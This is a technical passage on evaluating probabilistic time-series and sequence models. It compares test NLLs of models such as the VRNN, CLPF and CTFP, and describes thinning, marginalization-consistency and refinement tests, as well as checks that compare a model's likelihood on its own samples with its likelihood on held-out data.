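- Geometric Brownian motion, a common model of stock prices, follows dX = 0.2X dt + 0.1X dW, where dW is a random shock.
- The linear process has a pull that changes over time: dX = (0.5 sin(t) X + 0.5 cos(t)) dt + 0.2/(1 + e^(−t)) dW.
- The autoregressive process shows only one of four linked variables, so its future depends on more than its current value.
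- The stochastic Lorenz curve is a three-dimensional chaotic system with added noise.

For the first three, Deng and colleagues trained the models on observations at times drawn from a Poisson process with rate 2 over 30 time units, then tested them at rates 2 and 20. The Lorenz curve covered 2 time units and was tested at rates 20 and 40. *Continuous Latent Process Flows* reports these test NLLs, where lower is better.

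| Process and test rate | VRNN | CLPF | CTFP | Latent CTFP | Latent ODE | Latent SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, rate 2 | 0.425 | 0.444 | 2.940 | 1.472 | 1.916 | 1.243 |
| Geometric, rate 20 | −0.650 | −0.698 | 0.678 | −0.158 | 1.796 | 1.778 |
| Linear, rate 2 | −0.634 | −0.831 | −0.471 | −0.468 | 0.900 | 0.082 |
| Linear, rate 20 | −1.665 | −1.939 | −1.778 | −1.784 | 0.847 | 0.217 |
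| Autoregressive, rate 2 | 1.832 | 1.322 | 383.593 | 249.839 | 4.872 | 3.594 |
| Autoregressive, rate 20 | 2.675 | −0.077 | 51.950 | 43.007 | 4.765 | 3.603 |
| Lorenz, rate 20 | 2.237 | −2.620 | 0.489 | 1.419 | 9.117 | 7.740 |
| Lorenz, rate 40 | 1.753 | −3.963 | −0.586 | −0.077 | 9.115 | 8.256 |

The true NLL is known for geometric Brownian motion, at 0.388 for an observation rate of 2 and −0.788 for a rate of 20. The VRNN has the best score of the six models at rate 2, 0.037 above the true value. At rate 20 it is 0.138 above, compared with 0.090 for the CLPF. The random part of such a process shrinks with the square root of the gap between observations, so observations ten times as dense should lower the NLL by about ½ ln 10 = 1.15. The VRNN's NLL falls by 1.08, so the model has evidently learned most of the effect of the gap. The latent ODE's NLL falls by only 0.12.

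The effect of denser scoring varied by process. On the autoregressive process, the VRNN got worse at rate 20 while the CLPF improved a lot. On the Lorenz curve, the VRNN was far behind at both rates. On the linear process, the VRNN fell from second place to fourth, 0.27 behind the CLPF, but it improved by about 1 nat and remained well ahead of the latent ODE and the latent SDE.

Deng and colleagues then generated samples from the VRNN and the CLPF, both trained on the linear process, at a spacing of 0.01 over the full 30 time units. The CLPF's samples shared important visual features with the true process, while the VRNN's did not look like it.

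The models that decode each time separately do badly for a simpler reason. They add fresh noise to every value, however close together the times are. When Deng and colleagues made the CLPF decode each time separately, its NLL at the lower rate rose on all four processes, from −0.831 to −0.326 on the linear one and from −2.620 to 7.924 on the Lorenz curve. Changing two other parts of the model gave mixed results.

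The second comparison used three regularly recorded datasets that Deng and colleagues did not generate from equations of their own: a simulated hopping robot, hourly air-quality and weather data from Beijing, and heart recordings. The test grids again came from a Poisson process at rate 2.

| Dataset (test NLL) | VRNN | CLPF, first version | CLPF, second version | CTFP | Latent CTFP | Latent ODE | Latent SDE |
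|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | −15.876 | −14.694 | −10.873 | −7.598 | −12.693 | 23.551 | 3.071 |
| Beijing | −1.204 | −0.619 | −0.486 | −0.170 | −0.480 | 2.540 | 1.512 |
| Heart recordings | −2.035 | −1.575 | −1.519 | −1.281 | −1.659 | −0.533 | −1.358 |

The VRNN has the best NLL on all three datasets. The CTFP's scores are exact and the others are upper bounds, so the VRNN's true NLL is no higher than the table shows. The VRNN also has the lowest average error when predicting each observation from the real ones before it. On the Beijing data, its error is 0.519, against 0.542 for the better CLPF.

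At a spacing of 0.01, the VRNN trained on the Beijing data again produced no samples that resembled the data. Its paths tended to converge and varied little after about 1,500 steps, which is 15 time units (the paper gives 1.5, apparently an error). At spacings of 0.2 and 0.5, its samples looked different from those at 0.01.

These failures are visible in plots of a few samples, but Deng and colleagues did not quantify them. The plots also don't show which of two possible causes is responsible. The VRNN's transitions may be wrong at short gaps, or small errors may build up because the model continues its own output for 3,000 steps after training on sequences of about 60. A score computed on real prefixes at rate 2 would not detect either problem.

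### How much room a good score leaves

An earlier experiment allows a rough estimate of the first possibility. *Modeling Continuous Stochastic Processes with Dynamic Normalizing Flows* (Deng, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the CTFP, tested a VRNN on an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with a known true NLL. After training at rate 2, the VRNN scored 2.729 at that rate, 0.007 nats per observation above the true NLL of 2.722. At rate 20 it scored 1.939, which was 0.051 nats above the true NLL of 1.888 and tied with the best of the continuous models.

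A model that is exact at gaps above 0.01 but uses twice the correct standard deviation at shorter ones would lose ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.318 nats at each short gap. Short gaps are 2% of all gaps at rate 2 and 18% at rate 20, so its average losses would be 0.006 and 0.058 nats, close to the VRNN's. Its samples at a spacing of 0.01 would have squared increments about four times too large. The VRNN may not have had this fault, but its scores at both rates don't rule it out.

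The scores on real data also differ a lot between the two papers. In the 2020 paper, the VRNN scored 9.113 on the hopping robot and 0.604 on the Beijing data, well behind the CTFP on both. In the 2021 paper, it scored −15.876 and −1.204 and was ahead. The difference probably comes from details of data preparation and training, which strongly affect densities of continuous values.

### A dense reference built from 168 points

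The simulated processes have a ground truth at a spacing of 0.01, because a program can simulate the equation at any spacing. The Beijing data have only hourly weather readings, so they provide no ground truth at that spacing. Each sequence covers one week, or 168 readings. Deng and colleagues rescaled the week to 30 time units, so readings are about 0.18 units apart and a spacing of 0.01 corresponds to about three and a half minutes.

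Deng and colleagues drew random observation times and gave each one the value of the nearest hourly reading, which turned the data into a step function. A dense sample of this reference repeats the same value about 18 times and then jumps to the next. The short-term pattern in the reference therefore comes from the data preparation, and a model that produced realistic weather every three minutes would not match it.

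The training and test sequences contain the same repeats. At rate 2, about 16% of observations fall nearest to the same recorded hour as the one before, so they have exactly the same values. These repeats are spikes where a very narrow density scores highly. The VRNN receives the time of each observation and the gap since the last one, so it could in principle learn to recognize them. Predicting a repeat with a standard deviation of 0.001, the size of the noise that Deng and colleagues added to the training data, gives about 6 nats per variable. The 2020 paper lists three variables for this dataset, so the repeats could add almost 3 nats to the average score per observation, compared with the VRNN's lead of 0.585 over the better CLPF.

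This could also explain how the samples fail. A model that has learned to copy the last value with almost no noise at short gaps will barely move when it generates at a spacing of 0.01. If it also pulls each value 0.5% of the way toward the average at each step, the difference between any two paths will shrink by more than 99.9% over 1,500 steps. The paths would converge and show little variation, as the VRNN's did. This is a guess, and the published results do not test it.

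The loss of variation is a real failure, whatever its cause. The hourly readings show that Beijing's weather keeps changing through the second half of a week, but the VRNN's paths did not. The difference in fine texture is much weaker evidence of failure, because the reference data contain no real information about variation shorter than one hour.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by generating only at times that have recordings. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, trains a model on irregular observations alone, then generates full sequences on the original grid, where there are real values to compare with. For the Beijing data, that would mean training on about 60 observations a week and generating all 168 hours. The test would be less demanding, with a spacing of 0.18 instead of 0.01, but it would compare the samples with actual weather.

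## Testing a model on time points it was not trained on

In the thinning test, an evaluator hides part of a dense record during training, then tests the model at the hidden times. Two other tests need no hidden data because they only compare the model's samples with each other. The consistency test checks whether samples from dense and sparse grids agree at the times they share. The refinement test checks whether the samples' statistics converge as the grid and the solver's steps get finer.

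### The thinning test

1. Take sequences recorded at a fine, even spacing and set some of them aside whole.
2. Delete most of the points from the rest and train the model on what remains.
3. Generate new sequences at every time on the original grid.
4. Compare them with the sequences set aside, which still have all their points.
5. Do the same with a copy of the model trained on the full sequences.

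The last step shows how much of the error comes from the missing points and how much from the model itself. The comparison must include statistics that depend on neighboring points, such as the sum of squared increments, because a histogram of single values would not reveal an error like the fixed-step model's. Two-sample checks such as the discriminative score and Context-FID can also compare whole sequences.

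The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how the evaluator deletes points. If the evaluator keeps each point with probability 0.3, about 30% of the gaps in the training data are still one grid step long, so the data include direct evidence about the finest spacing. If the evaluator instead keeps every third point, the amount of data is about the same, but no gap is shorter than three grid steps. This makes the test much harder, and it better imitates an instrument that never takes two readings close together.

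*Closing the Loop* runs this kind of test by training on irregular observations and generating on the original grid. Many existing benchmarks could be used for such a test without new data. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2026) use records from US weather stations after randomly deleting 95% of the observations. They score forecasts of the remaining readings, but the deleted readings could be used to check a model's samples at the times in between. About one in 20 gaps between the remaining readings still separates two readings that were adjacent in the original record.

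### The consistency test

Suppose a model generates hourly temperatures for a day, and an evaluator keeps only the values at noon and 6 p.m. These pairs should have the same distribution as pairs that the model generates when asked for those two times alone. This property is marginalization consistency. Let Q be the set of requested times, y the values at those times, X the observed history, and S the points to drop. The model is consistent if

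∫ p(y | Q, X) dy_S = p(y₋S | Q₋S, X)

for every choice of Q and S, where the subscript −S means "without S". The left side is the distribution after generating everything and ignoring S. The right side is the distribution when nobody asks for S in the first place.

Suppose a model gives a distribution for every finite set of times. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, these distributions all come from a single random process if the order in which the times are listed makes no difference and removing some times leaves the distribution for the rest unchanged. A model that violates either condition doesn't describe a single process, so its distribution for noon can depend on whether 1 p.m. is also in the set.

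Klötergens and colleagues measured consistency as follows:

1. For each of 100 test cases, request one value of every variable at random times, and draw 1,000 samples.
2. Keep two randomly chosen variables and discard the others.
3. Request only those two variables at the same times, and draw another 1,000 samples.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of pairs.
5. Draw the two-variable samples again with a different random seed, and measure how far apart two sets from the same request fall by chance.

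The distance used is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square gap possible when each sample in one set is paired with a sample in the other. For a consistent model, the distance in step 4 divided by the distance in step 5 is near 1.

Comparing pairs of values matters because the fixed-step model would pass a check on single values. Two values 0.5 time units apart have a correlation of 0.607 if the model generates them directly, but almost zero if it takes 50 short steps between them. The 2-Wasserstein distance between these two distributions of pairs is 0.46. Finding the fault does not require a dense record.

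### Good joint scores and poor single forecasts

A model can have excellent joint likelihood and still fail this test. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregularly Sampled Time Series with Missing Values*, Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues (2024) introduced ProFITi, a normalizing flow that forecasts future values jointly. They required the model to condition on the history, handle any number of values and ignore the order in which a user lists them, but they did not require consistency. ProFITi's log-likelihood was on average 2.0 nats higher than the previous best model's.

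ProFITi sorts the requested values by time and turns independent random numbers into forecasts, letting each forecast depend on the random numbers of earlier ones. In a simplified version with one layer, where each random number has variance 1, the second forecast might be 0.8 times the first random number plus 0.6 times the second, which gives a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If a user asks for the second value alone, the forecast is 0.6 times a single random number, with a variance of 0.36. If the true variance is 1, this forecast is much too narrow, and its average log-likelihood is 0.38 nats lower than that of a forecast with the correct variance.

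Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Marginalization Consistent Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregular Time Series*, found this weakness in practice and proposed a consistent alternative, MOSES. Klötergens and colleagues later built another, CircuITS. The table gives NLLs for all three models in nats per value (lower is better). The joint score covers all the requested values together, and the single score covers each value requested on its own. The models forecast the next three time steps from 36 hours of a patient's record or three years of weather data.

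| Dataset | ProFITi: joint | ProFITi: single | MOSES: joint | MOSES: single | CircuITS: joint | CircuITS: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stations | −3.226 | −3.324 | −3.357 | −3.355 | −3.789 | −3.717 |
| PhysioNet (intensive care) | −0.647 | −0.016 | −0.491 | −0.271 | −0.550 | −0.287 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | −0.377 | 0.408 | −0.305 | 0.163 | −0.574 | 0.095 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | −1.777 | 0.500 | −1.668 | −0.634 | −2.113 | −0.731 |

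On MIMIC-IV, ProFITi is 0.11 nats better than MOSES on the joint score but 1.13 nats worse on single values. Longer forecasts can be worse still. On recordings of body movement, with a quarter of each recording as history, NeuralFlows, a much simpler model that treats every value as an independent Gaussian, scored 1.169 on both measures. ProFITi was better on the joint score, at 0.597, but worse on single values, at 1.878, so NeuralFlows would have been the better choice for forecasting one value at one time.

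Yalavarthi and colleagues explain why a consistent model cannot fail this way. Dropping the same time points from two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. If the divergence between the true distribution and a consistent model is 0.5 nats over a 12-value forecast, it is at most 0.5 nats for any one of those values. A low divergence on a sparse grid does not guarantee a low divergence on a denser one.

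### How much consistency costs

MOSES mixes several Gaussian processes and then transforms each value separately with a one-variable flow. The covariance of two forecasts depends only on the history and on those two requests, so dropping a request removes its row and column from the covariance matrix and leaves the rest unchanged. The mixture weights can depend only on the history. Yalavarthi and colleagues list this as a limitation, because it seems natural for a model to use different components for short-term and long-term forecasts.

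ProFITi's joint likelihood was only slightly better than that of MOSES, by between 0.07 and 0.16 nats on the three medical datasets. Some of that lead came from how ProFITi processes the history. When Yalavarthi and colleagues gave it the same encoder as MOSES, it lost its lead on both MIMIC datasets.

MOSES has more trouble when several variables can each go one of two ways. Klötergens and colleagues simulated four independent series that start flat and then each drift up or down. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a plain mixture needs 16 components. MOSES scored −0.340 nats per value with 10 components and −0.290 with 16 (lower is better), so the extra components did not help, probably because the mixture became hard to train. ProFITi scored −1.253 and CircuITS −1.280.

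CircuITS is a probabilistic circuit, which builds a joint distribution by repeatedly multiplying and mixing simpler ones. It gives each variable two to four candidate distributions, such as "drifts up" and "drifts down". It then adds the variables one at a time, and after each addition it mixes the combinations back down to a few. In the simulated example, two candidates per variable are enough. The mixing weights again depend only on the history, and the consistency ratios ranged from 0.80 to 1.01 on four datasets. Klötergens and colleagues attribute the 0.80 to sampling noise. When they let the weights depend on the requested times, the ratio rose to between 4.7 and 5.5 on the medical datasets and to 1.25 on the weather data.

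CircuITS had the best joint score in 18 of 20 settings, so a model can be consistent without losing likelihood. This makes sense because the true process is itself consistent, so requiring consistency does not exclude it. However, CircuITS needs several mixture components to approximate a simple linear relationship between two variables, and its result depends slightly on the order in which it adds the variables. It also trains more slowly. On MIMIC-III, with 12 hours of history and 36 to forecast, one pass through the training data took 40 seconds, compared with 13 for MOSES and 15 for ProFITi. The same research group developed all three models, and the CircuITS paper reuses some of the scores from the MOSES paper.

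A consistent model with a better likelihood can still produce worse samples. When forecasting two years of weather from two years of history, CircuITS had a joint negative log-likelihood (NLL) of −3.585 nats per value, compared with −1.550 for MOSES. But its energy score was 10.71, about twice MOSES's 5.33. The energy score measures how far samples fall from the real values, with a correction for how spread out the samples are, and lower is better. NeuralFlows had a far worse joint NLL than CircuITS, 1.436, but a better energy score, 8.448. Klötergens and colleagues explain that likelihood rewards a sharp density on the observed values, while the energy score penalizes occasional samples that land far away. The weather variables include snowfall and snow depth, and exact zeros in them probably reward the same narrow spikes as the zeros from the meter.

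### Independent noise passes the consistency test

A model that adds independent noise to every value, such as the latent ODE, can be perfectly consistent, because dropping a time point removes that point's noise and changes nothing else. But the noise makes its sample paths discontinuous.

Deng and colleagues introduced the CTFP in 2020 and compared it with the latent ODE. The CTFP applies a smooth flow to a Brownian path, has continuous paths and is consistent. The researchers trained the models on geometric Brownian motion at an observation rate of 2 and tested them at rates of 2 and 20. The results are NLLs in nats per observation.

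| Model | Rate 2 | Rate 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 3.106 | 1.928 |
| CTFP | 3.107 | 1.929 |
| VRNN | 3.762 | 3.492 |
| Latent ODE | 3.826 | 5.935 |

On the denser grid, the true NLL falls by 1.18 nats, while the latent ODE's rises by 2.11. Deng and colleagues attributed the CTFP's advantage on this grid to continuity, and the results supported this view when they replaced its Brownian path with independent Gaussian noise.

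The comparison favors the CTFP, because geometric Brownian motion is exactly a Brownian path transformed by a smooth function. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is not, and on that process the CTFP's NLL was 0.18 nats above the true value at rate 2 and 0.05 nats above it at rate 20.

### The refinement test

Models built on differential equations have two step sizes. One is the spacing of the values they output. The other is the internal step of the numerical solver, which can be much shorter. An evaluator should vary them separately:

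1. Fix the output times and halve the solver's step until the statistics at those times stop changing.
2. Keep that solver step and halve the output spacing, checking that the statistics change as they should for the kind of process involved.

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process from the fixed-step example shows why the solver's step size matters. Suppose a model has learned the equation perfectly and its samples are generated with the Euler method, the simplest solver. At each step of length h, the method multiplies the current value by 1 − h and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2h.

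| Solver step | Variance of the values | Correlation of values 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 1.143 | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 1.053 | 0.590 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.605 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.607 |

The model is the same in every row. For short steps, halving the step roughly halves the error, so the remaining error is about as large as the last change. If the last halving changed the variance by 0.005, an evaluator can expect the variance to still be off by about 0.005.

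The solver's step size can change which model looks best. In *ABC*, Guo, Sornwanee and colleagues (2026) filled in missing video frames with a stochastic differential equation whose time is the video's own time, so longer gaps between frames receive more noise. They compared it with "chained bridges", which go from one frame to the next with the same total noise however much time passes, and with ordinary diffusion, which starts every frame from pure noise. The scores below are Fréchet video distances (lower is better), which compare the statistics of generated and real videos as a video-recognition network represents them. The videos are 16-frame clips of faces with very few real frames supplied, and the table shows each comparison model at its best setting.

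| Model | 250 solver steps | 500 solver steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chained bridges | 289.6 | 299.4 |
| ABC | 301.6 | 264.4 |
| ABC with an added pull toward the next known frame | 333.9 | 278.4 |
| Diffusion from noise | 649.8 | 277.4 |

Chained bridges are the best of the four methods at 250 steps and the worst at 500. Diffusion from noise more than halves its distance when the steps increase from 250 to 500, so most of its distance at 250 steps came from solver error. There is no reason to think the scores have settled at 500 steps. When Guo and colleagues supplied every fourth frame, a much easier task, ABC had the best scores on the face videos at both step counts.

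Once the solver's error is negligible, varying the output spacing can show what kind of path a model generates. The sum of squared increments over a unit of time is useful for this because how it changes on a finer grid depends on the kind of path.

| Kind of path | Effect of halving a short output spacing |
|---|---|
| Smooth, such as a vehicle's position | The sum halves |
| Diffusion, such as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process | The sum stays about the same |
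| Independent noise at each time | The sum doubles |

The sum also doubles for the fixed-step model. If it keeps growing for a model of a physical quantity, something is almost certainly wrong.

Guo and colleagues prove that chained bridges can match the data exactly at the requested times while the states the solver passes through between those times follow the wrong paths. If the requested times are the opening of the stock market, five seconds later, and five hours after that, both transitions get the same total noise. The price's variance per second is then 3,600 times as high in the first transition as in the second. The three requested prices may have exactly the right distribution, but the intermediate states are not a reliable price history.

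Sample statistics can also stop changing as soon as the time grid is made denser because the model has no finer detail to add. Roy, Moshfeghi and Smith (2026), in *High-Resolution Dynamic Functional Connectivity Generation with Graph-Variate Flow Matching*, generate records of how the electrical activity of different brain areas varies together. They divide each recording into 100 time windows and train a model to generate the sizes of 100 cosine waves that add up to the whole sequence. A cosine has a value at every instant, so the model can produce output on a denser grid without retraining.

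However, the fastest of the 100 waves completes 49.5 cycles per recording on any grid, or about 12 cycles a second in a four-second recording. A grid with 1,000 points samples the same curve more finely but adds no faster waves. Because the waves describe the logarithm of the connectivity, converting back can create some faster variation, but the generator did not learn that variation from the data.

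This model would pass a refinement test easily. A thinning test would be more informative, and the recordings still have 128 readings a second after preprocessing, or about five per window. But each training value is an average over a window, so an evaluator would have to compare the denser output with averages over shorter windows, which are noisier. A smooth curve through the longer averages would probably vary less than these shorter averages do.

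### When there is no dense record

The consistency and refinement tests work without a dense record, but they can only reject a model, and passing them does not establish that its volatility is right. Guo and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a process with almost any volatility can be steered so that its values at a chosen set of times have exactly the data's distribution. One such model could have a volatility of 0.4 and another 0.8. Both would be single, consistent processes with the same held-out likelihood at those times, and the statistics of both would settle on finer grids. Their squared increments would add up to 0.16 and 0.64 per time unit, respectively, but choosing between the models would require information beyond the likelihood and these tests.

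A few short, dense recordings may be enough to test a model between the time points it was trained on. For example, a hospital that takes most patients' blood pressure hourly may have continuous readings for some of them. Those patients are usually sicker, so their blood pressure may vary differently, but their readings would at least show whether the model's minute-to-minute variation is plausible.

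An evaluator who knows whether a quantity is smooth also knows which row of the table on squared increments should apply. Physical limits give a more direct check. Suppose a model learns from a car's position along a road, recorded once a minute, and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 100 meters to each value. If the car's top speed is 50 meters a second, it can travel up to 3,000 meters in a minute, so the noise is hard to notice at one-minute spacing. At one-second spacing, the noise alone would move the car more than 50 meters, farther than it can travel, in about 72% of steps. Evaluators can count these impossible steps without a dense record, but a model that never exceeds the car's top speed could still generate the wrong journey.

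If the equations behind the data are known, an evaluator can simulate them on a dense grid and run the thinning test on the simulation. This shows whether the training method can recover the fine detail of that kind of process from sparse readings. It does not show that the equations describe the real system, or that a model trained on real data has recovered that system's fine detail.

Without known equations, the best remaining option is to thin the sparse data further. With hourly temperature readings, for example, one can train a model on every eighth reading and test whether it reproduces the rest. Success is only weak evidence that a model trained on all the hourly readings could reproduce temperatures every seven or eight minutes, because temperature changes for different reasons on the two scales. Much of the change over eight hours comes from the daily cycle of heating and cooling,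 while changes within a few minutes come from passing clouds and gusts of wind.

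## Checks that use the model's own probabilities

The consistency and refinement tests compare samples with other samples. An evaluator who can also compute the model's probabilities can score the model's samples the same way as the held-out data and check whether the two averages agree, which takes less computation than those tests.

### Scoring the model's own samples

Let p be the true distribution and q the model. The two scores average the same quantity over different sequences:

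Held-out NLL = E[−log q(x)], with x drawn from p

Sample NLL = E[−log q(x)], with x drawn from q

One check compares the model's average negative log-probability on held-out data, which is its log loss, with the same average on its own samples, which estimates its entropy. If the model distribution q equals the data distribution p, the two averages are equal in expectation, so a difference larger than sampling error shows that the model is wrong. The check doesn't require knowing the entropy of the data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model "entropy calibrated" when the two averages match.

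The fitted on/off model has a held-out NLL of 0.362 nats per reading. Logs sampled from the model stay in the same state 80% of the time, so their NLL under the model is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. The difference is nearly four times the model's KL divergence of 0.037. Over 1,000 readings, it adds up to about 139 nats, while the total for a single log typically varies by less than 20 nats by chance.

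The coin-flip model passes this check because its uncertainty exactly equals its NLL, so agreement between the two scores is weak evidence that a model is good.

### Why a better score is not a better sample

A generated sequence can have a high probability and still be a poor sample. The most probable log of the on/off machine stays in one state for all 1,000 readings, with an NLL of about 0.106 nats per reading. Real logs average 0.325, and about 95% of them fall between 0.28 and 0.37. A constant log is far more probable than any one of these typical logs, but there are about 10^141 typical logs and only two constant ones, so real logs are almost never constant.

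The typical set of a distribution contains the sequences whose NLL per step is close to the entropy. As sequences get longer, nearly all samples fall in this set, even though the most probable sequence usually lies outside it. A generated sequence's NLL can therefore be too low as well as too high. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) shows that the model's uncertainty falls well below its normal range when text starts repeating and rises well above it when text turns to gibberish.

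*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to detect unfamiliar data. Image models sometimes give a higher likelihood to a different dataset than to the one they were trained on, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar data. The paper's test instead checks whether the likelihoods are typical of the model, and it detected the unfamiliar dataset in several of these cases.

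*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that judging whether a sequence is typical requires choosing a feature to judge it by, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one feature to another. The check here uses the NLL, so it can miss an absurd sequence whose NLL is ordinary.

### Generated text compared with human text

The classic experiment is in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). They gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of 5,000 web documents and had it continue each one up to a total of 200 tokens. They then computed the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 Large itself. The last column shows how often a text ended with at least three consecutive copies of the same phrase.

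| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search, 16 sequences | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

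Only the last row tests the model by itself, since the others use a decoding rule that changes the model's distribution. Plain samples have nearly twice the perplexity of human text, a difference of 0.61 nats per token. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability is too high. Once the model samples one of them, it must continue from an unusual context.

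Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding rule should produce text with a perplexity close to that of human text. But an evaluator can adjust almost any rule until it does, and a match obtained that way is no longer evidence that the samples are good. A temperature slightly above 0.9 or top-k sampling with k between 40 and 640 would match the human figure. Holtzman and colleagues found that text from plain or top-k sampling had coherence problems at such settings, and they preferred top-p. In a combined measure of quality and diversity that uses human ratings, top-p scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, and plain sampling scored 0.67.

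### Generated images compared with real ones

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, recommend the same comparison for images. A good model's samples should have a histogram of likelihoods that matches that of the training images, a condition they call "necessary, but not sufficient". Samples from PixelCNN++, a network that generates an image pixel by pixel, had much higher likelihoods than real photographs. For a small normalizing flow, the likelihoods of samples and photographs matched much more closely.

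They also reported average log-likelihoods for test images and for samples, which the table shows for clothing pictures with 784 pixels and photographs with 3,072 values. Higher is better for the test images, and the samples' average should match the test images' average.

| Model | Clothing: test images | Clothing: own samples | Photographs: test images | Photographs: own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
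| Single Gaussian | 294.4 | 309.3 | 5,060.4 | 5,270 |
| Smaller flow | 613.3 | 646.8 | 2,088 | 2,161 |
| Larger flow | 1,749 | 1,978 | 4,776 | 5,018 |

On clothing images, the larger flow has a much better held-out likelihood than the smaller one, but its samples are about seven times as far from the test images (229 against 34). Ranking the models by likelihood would not show this difference in their samples.

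The samples score better than the test images in all six comparisons, whereas plain samples from GPT-2 score worse than human text. One likely reason the image samples score better is overfitting, which makes a density too narrow for new images. A Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood always gives its training data the same average score as its own samples, so a difference can appear only on new data. Comparing samples with held-out images is therefore safer than comparing them with training images.

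### When a model passes automatically

Particle physicists used a version of this check for years. They fitted a model to their data, simulated many datasets from it, and checked whether the real data's likelihood was typical of the simulated datasets. Heinrich's *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood* shows with simple examples that this check fails, and *How good are your fits?* (2010) calls the method "fatally flawed".

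*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives an example. Suppose we model waiting times with an exponential distribution with mean τ. The NLL of a time t is t/τ + ln τ, so the average NLL depends on the data only through their mean. Fitting sets τ equal to that mean, and the average NLL becomes 1 + ln τ for both the data and the model's samples. If buses come exactly every 5 minutes, the average NLL is 2.61 nats on both the real waiting times and the samples, even though the real times are all 5 minutes and the sampled times vary widely.

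Training can also scale a language model's logits up or down, and the scale that minimizes NLL makes the average entropy of its predictions on real prefixes equal to its average NLL. If we sampled one token after each real prefix, the sampled tokens would therefore have almost the same average NLL as the real ones. A useful check needs free-running samples that are long enough for the model to reach prefixes unlike its training data.

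*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that an adjustment can remove the difference between a model's average log-probability on real data and on its own samples. The adjustment raises the probability of every whole sequence to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one, using the power that gives the best expected likelihood on real data. The two averages then agree exactly, and the likelihood is at least as good as before. The rescaling requires a sum over all possible sequences, which is infeasible for a real language model, but approximations exist. A developer who uses one needs another check on the samples, because the adjustment itself brings the averages together.

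### The check on the three worked examples

The mixture example fails clearly. With coin flips as the noise and 1,000 readings per log, its samples have an NLL of 0.69 nats per reading, compared with 0.33 for real logs. The version that returns stored training logs 99% of the time fails in the other direction. With 10,000 stored logs, its samples have an NLL of only 0.012 nats per reading, because each stored log has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

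In the leak example, the model has a 0.5% chance per step of entering a permanent bad state, and the result depends on what it produces there. Suppose it writes text with a perplexity of 20, or 3.00 nats per token, until it fails. Its held-out NLL is 3.00 at every length. The table shows the average NLL of its samples for three kinds of failure.

| Output in the bad state | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
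|---|---|---|---|
| One token repeated forever | 2.95 | 2.38 | 0.60 |
| Wrong text with the same entropy as real text | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 3.24 | 4.71 | 9.28 |

Repetition and noise are obvious in long samples but hard to see in short ones. In the middle row, the samples' NLL over 1,000 tokens differs from the held-out NLL by only about 1.2 nats in total, although 99.3% of the samples have failed. Failures that change the NLL this little could include fluent text about the wrong subject, or a medical record that turns into another patient's.

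Opposite failures can also cancel out in the average NLL. If 28% of failures led to random tokens and 72% to repetition, the average would again be close to 3.00. A histogram with one value per sample would show the two groups, which is a good reason to compare whole distributions, as Just and Ghosal do.

The fixed-step example uses the transition for a gap of 0.5 at every gap. It passes the check at a spacing of 0.5, where real values and its own samples both average 1.190 nats per value. At a spacing of 0.01, its own samples still average 1.190, but real values average 0.822. The evaluator can find this fault without knowing that the true process would score −0.542, but does need real data with short gaps.

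Continuous values can cause a false alarm. In the example of the meter that reads exactly zero 40% of the time, real zeros fall at the peak of the model's narrow spike, while generated values scatter around it. The real data therefore have a log-likelihood 0.2 nats per value higher than the samples, however narrow the spike is. Rounding the samples to two decimal places, as the data are, removes the difference.

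### Breaking the score down

A single average can hide a fault that affects only a few steps. If the model assigns a separate probability to each step, an evaluator can group the steps in several ways.

Grouping held-out scores by position reveals the mixture, whose NLL on real logs falls from about 0.69 at the second reading to 0.33 within a few dozen readings. A good model's NLL would be about the same at every reading after the first, because the real machine's next state depends only on the current one. With text, a falling NLL is normal, because more context makes the next word easier to predict.

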